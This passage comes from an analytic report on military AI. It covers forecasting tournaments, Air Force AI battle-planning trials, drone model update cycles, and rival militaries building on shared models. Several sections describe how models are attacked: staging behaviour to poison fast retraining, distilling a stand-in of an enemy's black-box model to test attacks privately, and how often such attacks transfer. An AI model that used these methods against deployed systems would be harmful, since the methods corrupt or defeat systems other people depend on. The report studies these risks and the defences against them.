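A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game needs fewer past examples of the exact case it faces, so a shortage of them is a smaller handicap than it was in 2022. But reasoning can't replace a missing observation. If no sensor has seen under a camouflage net, the model may produce a sensible probability that a launcher is there, but it can't confirm whether one is.

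Models can also discuss how to weigh a launcher against a bus, often quite well. Whether they should set the value of L is a question about authority: who may accept a risk to civilians, and who answers for it afterwards. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion still looks right to that extent, but it now depends more on who ought to decide and less on what machines are unable to do. (Simulated crises with language models as leaders test their choices more directly.)

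### Why forecasting is not combat

Forecasting tournaments provide a cleaner test of prediction, because no model's training data contain the answers to questions about the future. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares its professional forecasters with AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points, a statistically significant gap.

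The result doesn't prove that the two are equal, and four of the ten professionals outscored every bot. Another comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result, with AI models probably level with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the latest human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving models with a fixed human baseline. The Metaculus result avoids this problem because people and bots answered the same new questions.

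Results from forecasting tournaments don't establish that AI now anticipates enemies as well as experienced officers do. In a tournament, someone else has already chosen the questions and set rules for what counts as a yes. Metaculus gives as a typical example the number of vehicles that Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A soldier who meets a new tactic usually has no such question to work from, because nobody thought to ask it. Tesla also doesn't change its deliveries to prove a forecaster wrong, while an enemy who learns what a staff expects has a reason to do something else.

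Metaculus also tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for getting a good average score, but a forecaster can get an excellent one without ever warning of an attack. Suppose an enemy launches a surprise attack on one day in 200, and a forecaster gives a 1% chance of attack every day. The average squared error is (199 × 0.01² + 0.99²) / 200, or 0.005, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% would earn 0.25. Tournament scores that compare forecasters with each other would reward a rival who predicted the attack, but they are also averages over many questions, and an army can lose a great deal on one day.

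### Planning aids in the Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on tasks closer to command. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) give companies about two weeks to build tools that propose "courses of action", short plans for dealing with a military problem. The experiments then compare the tools' results with those of human staff.

In the second DASH, in the summer of 2025, staff had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the AI plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. The official account, the Department of War's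 *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), said the tools were about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

Generating plans this quickly shifts the work to the people who check them. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, and finding subtle errors takes an expert. Checking even ten plans at three minutes each would take half an hour, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own.

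Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, that the tools in the third DASH, in September 2025, generated plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The developers of the best tool had cleaned up the briefing material by hand, rearranging spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. None of the tools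 was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. The comparison also favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance.

Even so, the scenario was unfamiliar to the software as well, and the best tool coped far better than the people did. It had about 20 pages of documents, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target, and it retained all of them. This is good evidence that AI can plan well in a new situation that someone has described correctly, but weak evidence of how it would plan if an enemy made that description wrong. To test that, the organisers could have changed a missile's real range after the briefing, as in Scenario Zero, and checked which planners noticed. They did introduce some surprises by hand, such as weather that closed an airfield,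 but the participants were told about them.

Later trials chained several tools together. In May 2026 one air battle manager said that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could now do five or six, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). This was one officer's impression, and analysts were still working on the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that Ohlund has since said the experiments are moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The scenarios now include rules of engagement that change during a mission. Such changes would be closer to SAIL-ON's upper levels of novelty, and the percentage of valid plans may stop being a good measure of success.

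### When a person has to take over

Abstention helps only if the person who takes over can act usefully in the time left. Ukrainian drones with automatic final guidance fly an average of about 1 km under it, which takes 40 seconds at 90 km/h. If the software abstains halfway, an operator has 20 seconds to look at the video, understand what is odd and decide what to do. An operator who needs ten seconds per drone can handle two that abstain at the same moment, but not three. New tactics make this worse because every drone in the area meets the same unfamiliar thing on the same day, so abstentions come in clusters.

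A headquarters has more time, but its workload can create the same problem. If a staff plans its operations around six taskings an hour and the tool stops working on an unfamiliar problem, the officers can complete about one an hour themselves. The other five will wait or go undone, however skilled the officers are.

People also misjudge when to step in. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that operators of automated military systems have both trusted them blindly and rejected their advice outright. An example of blind trust came in March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found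 that the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats more than on recognising false alarms. Minab may be an example of rejected advice, if officials did ignore the software's warnings that the intelligence was old.

Trust grew during the third DASH. Henley quotes First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first but found that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but good to build on. Treating the plans as drafts is sensible, but human takeover depends on whether officers can tell what is missing or wrong. A better test would insert known errors into the plans and count how many the officers caught.

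Loss of skill is harder to measure in such trials, since two weeks is too short for anyone to forget a job, but there is reason to expect it. In the earlier example, an analyst who classified every image handled 1,040 objects a day. With the software at its medium setting, the analyst sees 78, mostly the confusing ones. The analyst therefore gets less practice at ordinary work and has to handle the hardest cases without that practice. Armies can counter this by regularly exercising without the software, though this uses up some of the time it saved. Browne and Bailey would make the operators' training and the rules for intervention one of five conditions that a system must meet before an army fields it. Their proposal rests on argument rather than trial data, but it does treat the fallback as part of the system.

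A more basic difficulty is that novelty surprises people too. Chadwick and colleagues write that training and intelligence leave service members "ideally prepared for nearly every reasonable novelty", which is hard to reconcile with their own account of NATO's surprises over Serbia. Gallitelli argues that predictions from past experience can't show when an enemy will act unconventionally, and cites Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in 2022, both of which people failed to predict. The 48% in the third DASH is a smaller example, since the participants were professionals facing problems outside their usual work.

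Human performance therefore limits what abstention can achieve. If a system catches 70% of novelties and passes them to people who find a usable answer 48% of the time, about a third of the novelties get a usable answer. A perfect detector would raise that only to 48%. The DASH figure comes from a different task, so this is only an illustration, but the same kind of limit applies to any real pairing of software and people.

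A person who takes over need not do the whole job. Singh and colleagues' agents recovered much of their lost performance when someone just told them what had changed. In a headquarters, an officer who works out that the enemy's missiles now fly farther could enter the new range and let the software replan, which takes less than a minute. This division of work would suit an officer who is good at diagnosis and software that is good at planning. But the officer needs a source of information that the software lacks, such as a call from a surviving pilot. If both rely on the same feed or outdated record, the officer is likely to make the same mistake as the software.

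## Adaptation time: how fast a fielded system can be updated

Adaptation time is the time from first encountering a new enemy tactic to having a working update in the field. An officer who works out that enemy missiles now fly farther can correct one plan within minutes, but to correct thousands of drones, engineers have to change the model aboard them. The enemy benefits from its new tactic until they finish. Adaptation has six steps, and faster computers speed up only some of them.

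| Step | What has to happen | Does more computing power shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Somebody realises that the model is failing | A little, if reports of failures reach a computer |
| Collecting | Units record the new tactic and send the footage back | No |
| Labelling | People mark and name the objects | Partly, since software can propose labels for people to check |
| Training | A procedure adjusts the model's parameters | Yes |
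| Testing | Engineers try the model on new and old targets | Yes for stored images, no for test flights |
| Distributing | The new model reaches every weapon | No |

Suppose noticing the problem takes 10 days, collecting new images 5, labelling them 4, training the model 1, testing it 3 and distributing it 5, for a total of 28 days. Computers ten times as fast would save less than a day, while halving the time to notice the problem would save five. Engineers can overlap some steps, for example by labelling the first images while more arrive, so the true total may be a little lower.

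How quickly a unit notices a drop in its hit rate depends mainly on whether anyone learns the result of each strike. If a drone normally hits 75% of its targets, it will miss five in a row by chance only about once in every 1,000 sets of five strikes, so a unit can recognise a sudden collapse after a handful of strikes. If the rate only slips to 65%, the unit needs about 125 strikes for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Thirteen units with ten strikes each would have enough data only if they pooled it. Strike records also leave out every target that the software never flagged.

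### A simple model of updates

Suppose the enemy changes tactics every C days and an update takes R days. Drones hit 75% of their targets when the model is current and 15% when it is stale. These hit rates are illustrative. In each period of C days, the model is stale for R days and current for the remaining C − R, so as long as R is less than C the average hit rate is

75% × (C − R)/C + 15% × R/C

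If the enemy changes methods every 42 days (C), an update time (R) of 14 days gives an average hit rate of 55%, and 28 days gives 35%. If updates take 42 days or more, each one arrives after the enemy has changed methods again, and the average stays at 15%. A unit uses about 1.8 drones per hit at 55% and 6.7 at 15%.

Only the ratio of R to C matters. If the enemy starts to change every 21 days, an army with an R of 14 days drops to 35%, as if its own updates took twice as long. While R is below 42 days, each day cut from it adds about 1.4 percentage points. An army that cuts R from 180 days to 60 gains nothing, because R is still above 42.

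That last result depends on the enemy changing tactics on a fixed schedule, which is doubtful, because an enemy has little reason to abandon a tactic that still works. Suppose instead that the enemy needs 42 days after each update to find a tactic that works against the new model. Each cycle then has 42 good days and R bad ones.

| Update time R | Average if the enemy changes every 42 days | Average if the enemy answers each update after 42 days |
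|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 66% | 68% |
| 14 days | 55% | 60% |
| 28 days | 35% | 51% |
| 42 days | 15% | 45% |
| 182 days | 15% | 26% |

Speed helps in both versions, but in the second a slow update is still worth having.

The model leaves out several complications. Enemy units take up a new tactic gradually, so the hit rate falls over days or weeks, and some never change. An update may only partly restore performance. The enemy may use several tactics at once or return to an old one, in which case a late update can still help. The model also holds R and C fixed, though each side can try to speed up.

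### Six weeks, 15% and 75%

Opposing forces in Ukraine take an average of six weeks (42 days) to develop a countermeasure to new battlefield technology, according to a French parliamentary committee cited in CP24's *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026), a Canadian Press report. Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, said that software and communications that work today may no longer work in six or eight weeks.

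The six-week figure covers all new technology, including hardware, so the average for AI models alone could be quite different. A crew can paint a truck in an afternoon, while a new jammer takes much longer to design and build. The figure also measures the time from when a technology appears to when its countermeasure appears, which fits the second version of the model better than the first.

The two hit rates are less relevant to the question because they compare drones with and without autonomous navigation, and none of those drones was using a stale model. The rates are the midpoints of ranges that Bondar gives in her report for CSIS, where Ukrainian drones succeed about 10–20% of the time without autonomous navigation and 70–80% of the time with it. Several of her interviewees from the Ukrainian military and from companies agreed on these figures.

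The difference matters because, after a pilot has confirmed the target, navigation software mostly solves other problems, such as jamming, signal delay or an unsteady hand. Bondar reports that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50% without the software, so the gain depends partly on who is flying. A drone with an outdated recognition model and a working radio link would probably do better than 15%, since its pilot could still choose the target by eye.

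### How Ukraine keeps its models current

Ukrainian developers favour small models, which also help keep R short because, according to Bondar, engineers can retrain them quickly. Each model does one job, such as finding vehicles in footage from a particular type of drone. Companies build the software as a separate module, so they can replace it without redesigning the aircraft. Bondar's clearest timing is for the Zvook microphone network, which takes a week to update for a new sound.

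Avengers, the team behind the defence ministry's training data, learned early how quickly such data can lose value. At the start of the 2022 invasion, when it was still a volunteer group, it collected footage from fixed cameras along major roads and trained models to identify passing Russian equipment. After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer moved freely past cameras in most areas, and the models became much less useful. The team had to switch to drone footage, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes.

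Avengers responded by building a process for producing models. It wrote common labelling rules, covering details such as resolution and season, so that volunteers and private companies could label images consistently. It also set up a secure platform where a drone maker can train models on footage that matches its own camera and flight altitude. This shortens later updates because developers don't have to negotiate for data or agree on labels first.

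The platform, Avengers AI Labs, now holds more than 5 million annotated frames, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign country to get access. The British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. They will work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data.

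Ukraine also anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, to protect people who are still fighting. This is sensible, but the delay becomes part of R for any developer who depends on the platform. A two-week delay, for example, would use up a third of a six-week cycle. British companies are therefore better placed to make models that cope with poor links and missing satellite navigation, which the ministry asked for, than to respond to paint changes made this month.

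Raw footage is much more plentiful than labelled images. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine, which would take one person 250 years to watch at 2,000 hours a year. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames is about 46 hours of continuous video, although labellers normally choose frames from far more footage.

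A single update needs much less labelling. If it takes 3,000 frames and each takes 30 seconds to label, five people can finish the 25 hours of work in a day. Finding those frames may take longer. Avengers built models to help its analysts with labelling, but a model that doesn't recognise a striped truck can't be used to find more of them in the archive.

### Synthetic images and federated training

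Developers can avoid some of the collecting and labelling by generating synthetic images. For example, they build a three-dimensional model of a truck, give it thousands of paint schemes and place it under different light and weather. The program labels each image automatically, because it placed the objects in the scene. If the real truck is repainted, one good photograph of it may be enough to start generating new images.

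Rendered images are only as accurate as the developers' knowledge of the new object. Photographs can show how a truck is painted, but they give little information about how warm its engine cover gets or how a mine of unknown material reflects sonar. A model can also learn quirks of the rendering program that real footage lacks. Engineers therefore still need some real images, at least for testing.

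Federated learning, which Vasankari proposed as a way around secrecy, can save time too, because units send model updates over the network instead of large video files. Each unit k trains on its own n_k images and arrives at parameters w_k, and a central computer combines them:

w = Σ (n_k / N) × w_k

where N is the total number of images. This weighting is awkward when a tactic is new. Suppose 20 brigades have 1,000 images each, and only one has met the new vehicle. What that brigade's model has learned enters the shared model with a weight of 5%, and the other 19 brigades dilute it. The central computer could give that brigade more weight, but then one brigade's mistakes, or data that the enemy has corrupted, would also count for more.

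Some developers want weapons to update themselves. *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, describes a NATO-backed company whose drones can update their algorithms locally as the battlefield changes. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reports growing interest in real-time battlefield learning. Updating on the drone would nearly eliminate distribution time. But nobody can supply correct labels to a drone in flight, and engineers cannot test the changed model before the drone uses it. After a week, a unit's 50 drones might also be running 50 slightly different models, which would make failures very hard to trace.

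### Project AMMO

The largest reported cut in adaptation time comes from the US Navy. Project AMMO, which began in 2022 with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), updates the models that underwater drones use to find mines in sonar recordings. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at the DIU, said in a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain that deploying such models used to take six months and now took less than a week. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* puts the reduction, demonstrated at an exercise in autumn 2023, at 97%, which would bring six months down to five or six days.

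Much of the time saved came from getting new models to the drones faster. According to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Domino, one of the project's contractors, the Navy used to tie software updates to hardware maintenance, so sailors had to take a drone out of the sea to change its model. Now the Navy can send the new model remotely whenever the drone surfaces.

Domino claims a larger speedup than the DIU does, with retraining cut from 12 months to 6 days and deployment from 6 months to 6 days. But it also refers to a "6 day cycle", so it is unclear whether the two six-day periods are consecutive. In April 2026 the Navy awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, Stone (2026) quotes Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for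 Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". This is a seller's hypothetical example, and it assumes that someone already has sonar recordings of the Iranian mines.

The DIU figures are good evidence that an armed force can remove months of administrative and mechanical delay. They measure how quickly the Navy updated its models, not how many new mines the updated models found. Commander Eli Ford said the team had trained the new models against "an expanded threat environment", according to Verdict, which suggests new targets. But retraining is needed partly because a mine looks different on sand than on rock, and the sea floor doesn't change in response to the model. A mine also usually stays in place long enough for sailors to check a doubtful image, while a truck may leave before anyone can check.

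The Navy has since made "mean time to effect", a broader measure of speed, the main metric of its AI strategy, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO*.

### The costs of fast updates

An army in a hurry will be tempted to cut testing. When a tactic is new, there are few images of it, and most go into training. If engineers keep 50 for testing, the margin of error is 19 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 10,000 images under the same formula. They would need about 740 images to reduce it to 5 points. Rare errors are even harder to rule out. If a new model wrongly flags none of 300 civilian vehicles in a test, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, which is too high for a busy civilian road.

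In the simple model, skipping a three-day test reduces R from 28 days to 25 and raises the average hit rate from 35% to about 39%. But if some untested updates fail completely and leave the hit rate at 15% until the next update, the gain disappears once about 18% of updates are failures that the test would have caught. This calculation counts only hits on enemy targets. If a bad update can also make drones attack civilians, the test is worth doing at a much lower failure rate.

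The second problem is that a model can forget old targets while it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters handle both, and if engineers fine-tune only on images of the new targets, nothing in the training penalises changes that worsen detection of the old ones. Suppose a model detects 85% of green trucks and 20% of striped ones, and a quarter of the enemy's trucks are striped and the rest green. It detects about 69% of all trucks. After a rushed update it detects 80% of striped trucks but only 60% of green ones, and the total falls to 65%. Engineers who tested the update only on striped trucks would miss this decline.

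The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training set, much as KataGo's developer added ring positions to only a small share of its self-play games. Engineers should also test every update on old targets, using a fixed collection such as Avengers' separate set of test images. Both measures require an army to keep its old data in order. They matter because an enemy that notices an updated system missing green trucks can stop painting its trucks.

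Another option is to keep the old model unchanged and train an extra one for the new target. This avoids forgetting, but someone has to decide which model each drone should carry. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to 'Operate at the Wet Edge'*, Haase, an official in the Navy's Expeditionary Missions programme office, called tracking which models to use in which environments "an ongoing challenge".

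Fast updating also makes data poisoning easier. An enemy who knows that an army retrains every week on fresh footage can stage behaviour for the cameras, such as a harmless habit that the next model will learn to associate with launchers. If 200 of the 2,000 images in a quick update are staged, they make up 10% of the data, whereas the same 200 would make up 0.004% of a collection of 5 million. The small, recent datasets that let Ukraine's developers retrain quickly are easier to corrupt than a large archive.

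Staging ties up the enemy's own vehicles and crews, exposes them to attack and may not influence the model at all. Defenders can check surprising footage against another source, such as intercepted radio traffic or a different sensor, before they train on it. They can also compare the new model with the old one and have a person review every type of object on which the two disagree. These checks and Ukraine's delayed release of data both slow updates, but the delay at least gives analysts a chance to discover that a supposed new tactic was staged.

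### Hardware and human tactics

Updating a model, however quickly, cannot counter some changes in enemy tactics. Kazocins recalled that Ukrainian forces learned to detect Russian drones by their sound and shoot them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians then flew the drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range, a problem that retraining a model could not fix.

The American company Skydio had a similar problem with its X2 drone, which used fixed radio frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming in 2022. Bondar reports that Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a new drone, the X10D. Even adding a ready-made recognition kit to an existing drone can take from several weeks to a month, because engineers have to adjust it by hand for each type of drone. After that, new software can arrive in days, but the camera,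 chip and radio already aboard limit what it can do. Kazocins therefore warned NATO countries against stockpiling Ukraine's best drones for a future war.

People can change tactics faster than they can change hardware or software. Flying 400 metres higher takes an order and perhaps a short briefing, with no data to label. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a Hudson Institute report, Kasapoğlu argues something similar about the explosive boats Ukraine used against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Human operators controlled the boats by satellite link, so they could adapt to changing conditions, and the boats entered combat sooner than if Ukraine had developed and certified a fully autonomous system. The first publicly reported attack came eight months after the invasion began. Ukraine did not try both approaches side by side, so this is Kasapoğlu's judgment, but it is plausible because the early boats needed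 little more than a camera, a satellite link and an explosive charge.

Human adaptation spreads less easily than a model update, which reaches every connected drone in the same form. Each pilot has to learn a new trick, and some will learn it badly. The two methods can still compensate for each other's weaknesses. If skilled pilots take over whenever the model is out of date and hit 40% of targets, the middle of Bondar's range, the average hit rate for a 28-day update rises from 35% to about 52%. This equals the gain from making the update nearly 12 days faster, but it requires enough skilled pilots and unjammed radio links.

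## The same AI on both sides

An army gains when it updates its models faster than the enemy changes tactics, but the enemy can also use AI, sometimes "the same AI". This can mean that both armies have the same kind of capability, build on a shared model or chip, or have the identical system. Which of these is true determines what each army can learn about the other's weaknesses.

### How two armies come to have the same AI

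Armies often develop the same kind of capability separately because they face the same problem. Jamming affects both sides in Ukraine, so both wanted drones that could finish an attack without a radio link. Armies also imitate each other. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drone in mid to late 2023. In February 2024 a Ukrainian minister announced that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision the next month. Two drones with the same capability may still have no software in common.

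Two armies share a base when they start from the same public model or buy the same commercial chip. Anyone can download, run and modify the learned parameters of an open-weight model. If two armies fine-tune the same one on their own data, the resulting models will differ but probably keep some of the same weaknesses. A model's origin can be hard to see from outside, because the model can be built into other products under a new name while keeping the behaviour it learned in its original training, as the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese models.

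An army can get the same system as its enemy by capturing a working example, stealing or copying the model's file, or buying the system from a supplier that sells to both sides. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. An army can also make an imperfect copy through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. To do this, it only needs to be able to put questions to the teacher.

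### Russian and Ukrainian drones compared

Russian and Ukrainian AI drones have the same kind of capability and, in some cases, a partly shared base.

| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Vision software | Mostly adapted from open-source models, including YOLOv8 | Reportedly YOLOv5 in the V2U drone |
| Processors | Often off-the-shelf computers such as the Raspberry Pi | Nvidia Jetson computers in the V2U and some other drones |
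| Who selects the target | Usually an operator | Usually an operator, but software in the V2U |
| Example of a cheap drone | Hornet, about $5,000 to $12,000 | Molniya, from about $300 |

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of public programs that find and label objects in an image in a single pass. Much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on software like YOLOv8, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) describes the Russian V2U, a small attack drone that reportedly runs a trained YOLOv5 network. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in mid-2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication, so no operator could have chosen their targets.

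Both sides use commercial processors, though not necessarily the same ones. *Ukranian Drones*, an account by a reporter who spent 18 months visiting manufacturers and front-line units, mentions the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. The V2U carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer built for AI, on a Chinese circuit board. CSIS found 705 parts from Russian drones that could support AI in a Ukrainian intelligence database. Companies based in the United States made about 57% of the processors, while Chinese companies made less than 9% of all the parts. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported a Jetson in Russia's new S-71 cruise missile, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). Finding such a chip shows that a weapon could run AI, but doesn't prove that it does. The chip also gives an opponent a rough limit on how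 large a model the weapon can run, but little information about the model's blind spots.

A countermeasure that works against one side's "AI guidance" may fail or backfire against the other's, because similar capabilities can have different weaknesses. Once an operator has locked a Molniya onto a target, its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying it. Black and white stripes might stop a classifier from recognising a truck but make the truck easier for a Molniya to follow.

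The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use on the Ukrainian front line, and Russia was extensively deploying new versions of its Molniya and Geran drones with onboard target recognition. According to the article, Ukraine still has an edge because of its Western partners and fast innovation. The size of that edge is uncertain because the article relies heavily on a Ukrainian official and a Ukrainian drone specialist.

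### What Russia learned from the Hornet

Even with a captured drone, it can be hard to obtain an identical system. Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet, the American drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply trucks, but reverse-engineered only the hardware, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Ukrainian officials and manufacturers told CSIS that an enemy can copy hardware designs within weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer to reproduce. The Hornet also has a programmable self-destruct mode.

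*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) summarises analyses by Russian specialists, who still learned a good deal from debris and failed attacks. The Hornet typically locks onto a target from 300 to 500 metres away, and it sometimes missed because the automatic lock-on did not account for small obstacles. Crews can learn something from this about how the drone fails, but they can't use it to run thousands of tests on the drone's recognition model. Protection against such testing depends on the manufacturer. Ukraine may have learned more from the unencrypted software in the Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia than Russia learned from the Hornet.

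### Llama, DeepSeek and the Chinese military

The best-documented case of a military building on a rival country's public model involves Llama, a family of open-weight language models from the American company Meta. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from China's Academy of Military Science and several other institutions had used Llama to build a military model called ChatBIT. They designed it for intelligence analysis and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. They had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, and Reuters could not confirm what the model could do. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but the company has few ways to enforce its terms on a public model, as Daily Maverick (2024) noted in carrying the story.

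More recent evidence mostly concerns Chinese open-weight models. A dozen Chinese army tenders in 2025 named DeepSeek and one named Alibaba's Qwen, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images, and another document was a request for a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. A military laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under American export controls, to model infrared and electromagnetic signatures with DeepSeek and Qwen.

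The requests continued in 2026. In January the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support work with both models, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises the US House report. In May it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network without internet access. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and listed "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" as requirements. McFaul and Bresnick found the same two phrases in a notice from March 2025, so the July notice may be for a second project or a repeat of the first.

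These documents describe what the Chinese military wanted to buy. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. There is good evidence that Chinese units want these models for serious work, but much weaker evidence about how well the models perform in that work.

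Anyone can download the same models. Airbnb, for instance, told the House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on American servers for customer support. A foreign army could study the base model of a Chinese command system, though not the fine-tuned version. This access may not last. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting access to its most advanced models.

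Chinese military researchers have also used American models that nobody can download. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. One unit, which considered outside models unsuitable for classified work, had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks, according to the full story on MyJoyOnline. In the same story, Trevor Koverko, co-founder of an AI data company, says that this technique, called distillation, transfers only selected capabilities and leaves the new model weaker than the original. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), the study behind much of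 the Reuters review, notes that publication takes one to two years, so these papers describe work on the models of 2023 and 2024.

### What a copy is good for

The greatest benefit of having an opponent's model, or a closely related one, is being able to test against it in private. Suppose one paint pattern in 500 would hide a truck from the model. A unit that tries 20 patterns in combat has about a 4% chance of finding one that works, and the enemy may film every attempt. With a copy of the model, the unit can test 2,000 patterns in simulation, which raises the chance to 98%. The enemy sees none of these tests, so it can't start updating its model until the painted trucks are on the road.

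A distilled stand-in can serve the same purpose. Cheung describes a study in which researchers from two Chinese military universities and an undisclosed army unit distilled several models into a stand-in for a "black box", a model whose inner workings an attacker cannot see. They then built tools to attack the stand-in. The Chinese military also treats this as a threat to its own systems. In January 2026, researchers at its Army Engineering University published a paper warning that others could reconstruct a model from its outputs and proposing ways to mask what those outputs reveal.

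Testing an attack privately on a stand-in helps only if the attack also fools the real model, which is called attack transfer. If an attack succeeds against the stand-in 90% of the time, and 40% of those successes carry over to the real model, the attacker can expect to succeed 36% of the time. Attacks transfer because models trained on similar examples often rely on similar features. Models fine-tuned from the same base are likely to share more of these features, since fine-tuning starts from parameters that already encode them.

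A copy can also help predict the other side's choices. Suppose an enemy staff will send a convoy along one of four roads, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. An opponent with the same decision aid can enter a reconstruction of the enemy's situation and see which road the aid recommends. Suppose the reconstruction is good enough half the time, and the aid then picks the actual road 80% of the time. If the prediction is otherwise no better than a blind guess, it is right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 25% = 52.5% of the time overall. The reconstruction is the weak point because the opponent doesn't know the enemy's private intelligence or instructions. The enemy commander may also ignore the software. A staff that suspects its tool is predictable can pick at random among several good plans, though it will sometimes use the second-best one.

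### How often attacks transfer

Measurements of how well attacks transfer from one model to another vary widely. In RAND's test on small images, an attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data did about 85% as much damage as one with full knowledge. This suggests that attacks can transfer well between models that do the same simple task, even when the attacker develops them on a stand-in model with no known connection to the target.

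Attacks on Go programs transferred much less reliably. The ring-building adversary beat its original target almost every time, but older attacks won only 2.5% of games against a program with a different type of network. Attacks seem to transfer better between similar networks. In the test by Ju and colleagues, the original adversary succeeded about a third as often against a mixed network as against a purely convolutional one, the type it had trained to beat.

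An attack that beats one model doesn't always beat another with the same origin, however. The repaired versions of KataGo were the most closely related to the original, yet they lost few or no games to the old attacks because their further training had covered those attacks. A model can also be vulnerable even if attacks developed against other models rarely beat it. The Go program with the different network still lost most games to an adversary trained specifically against it.

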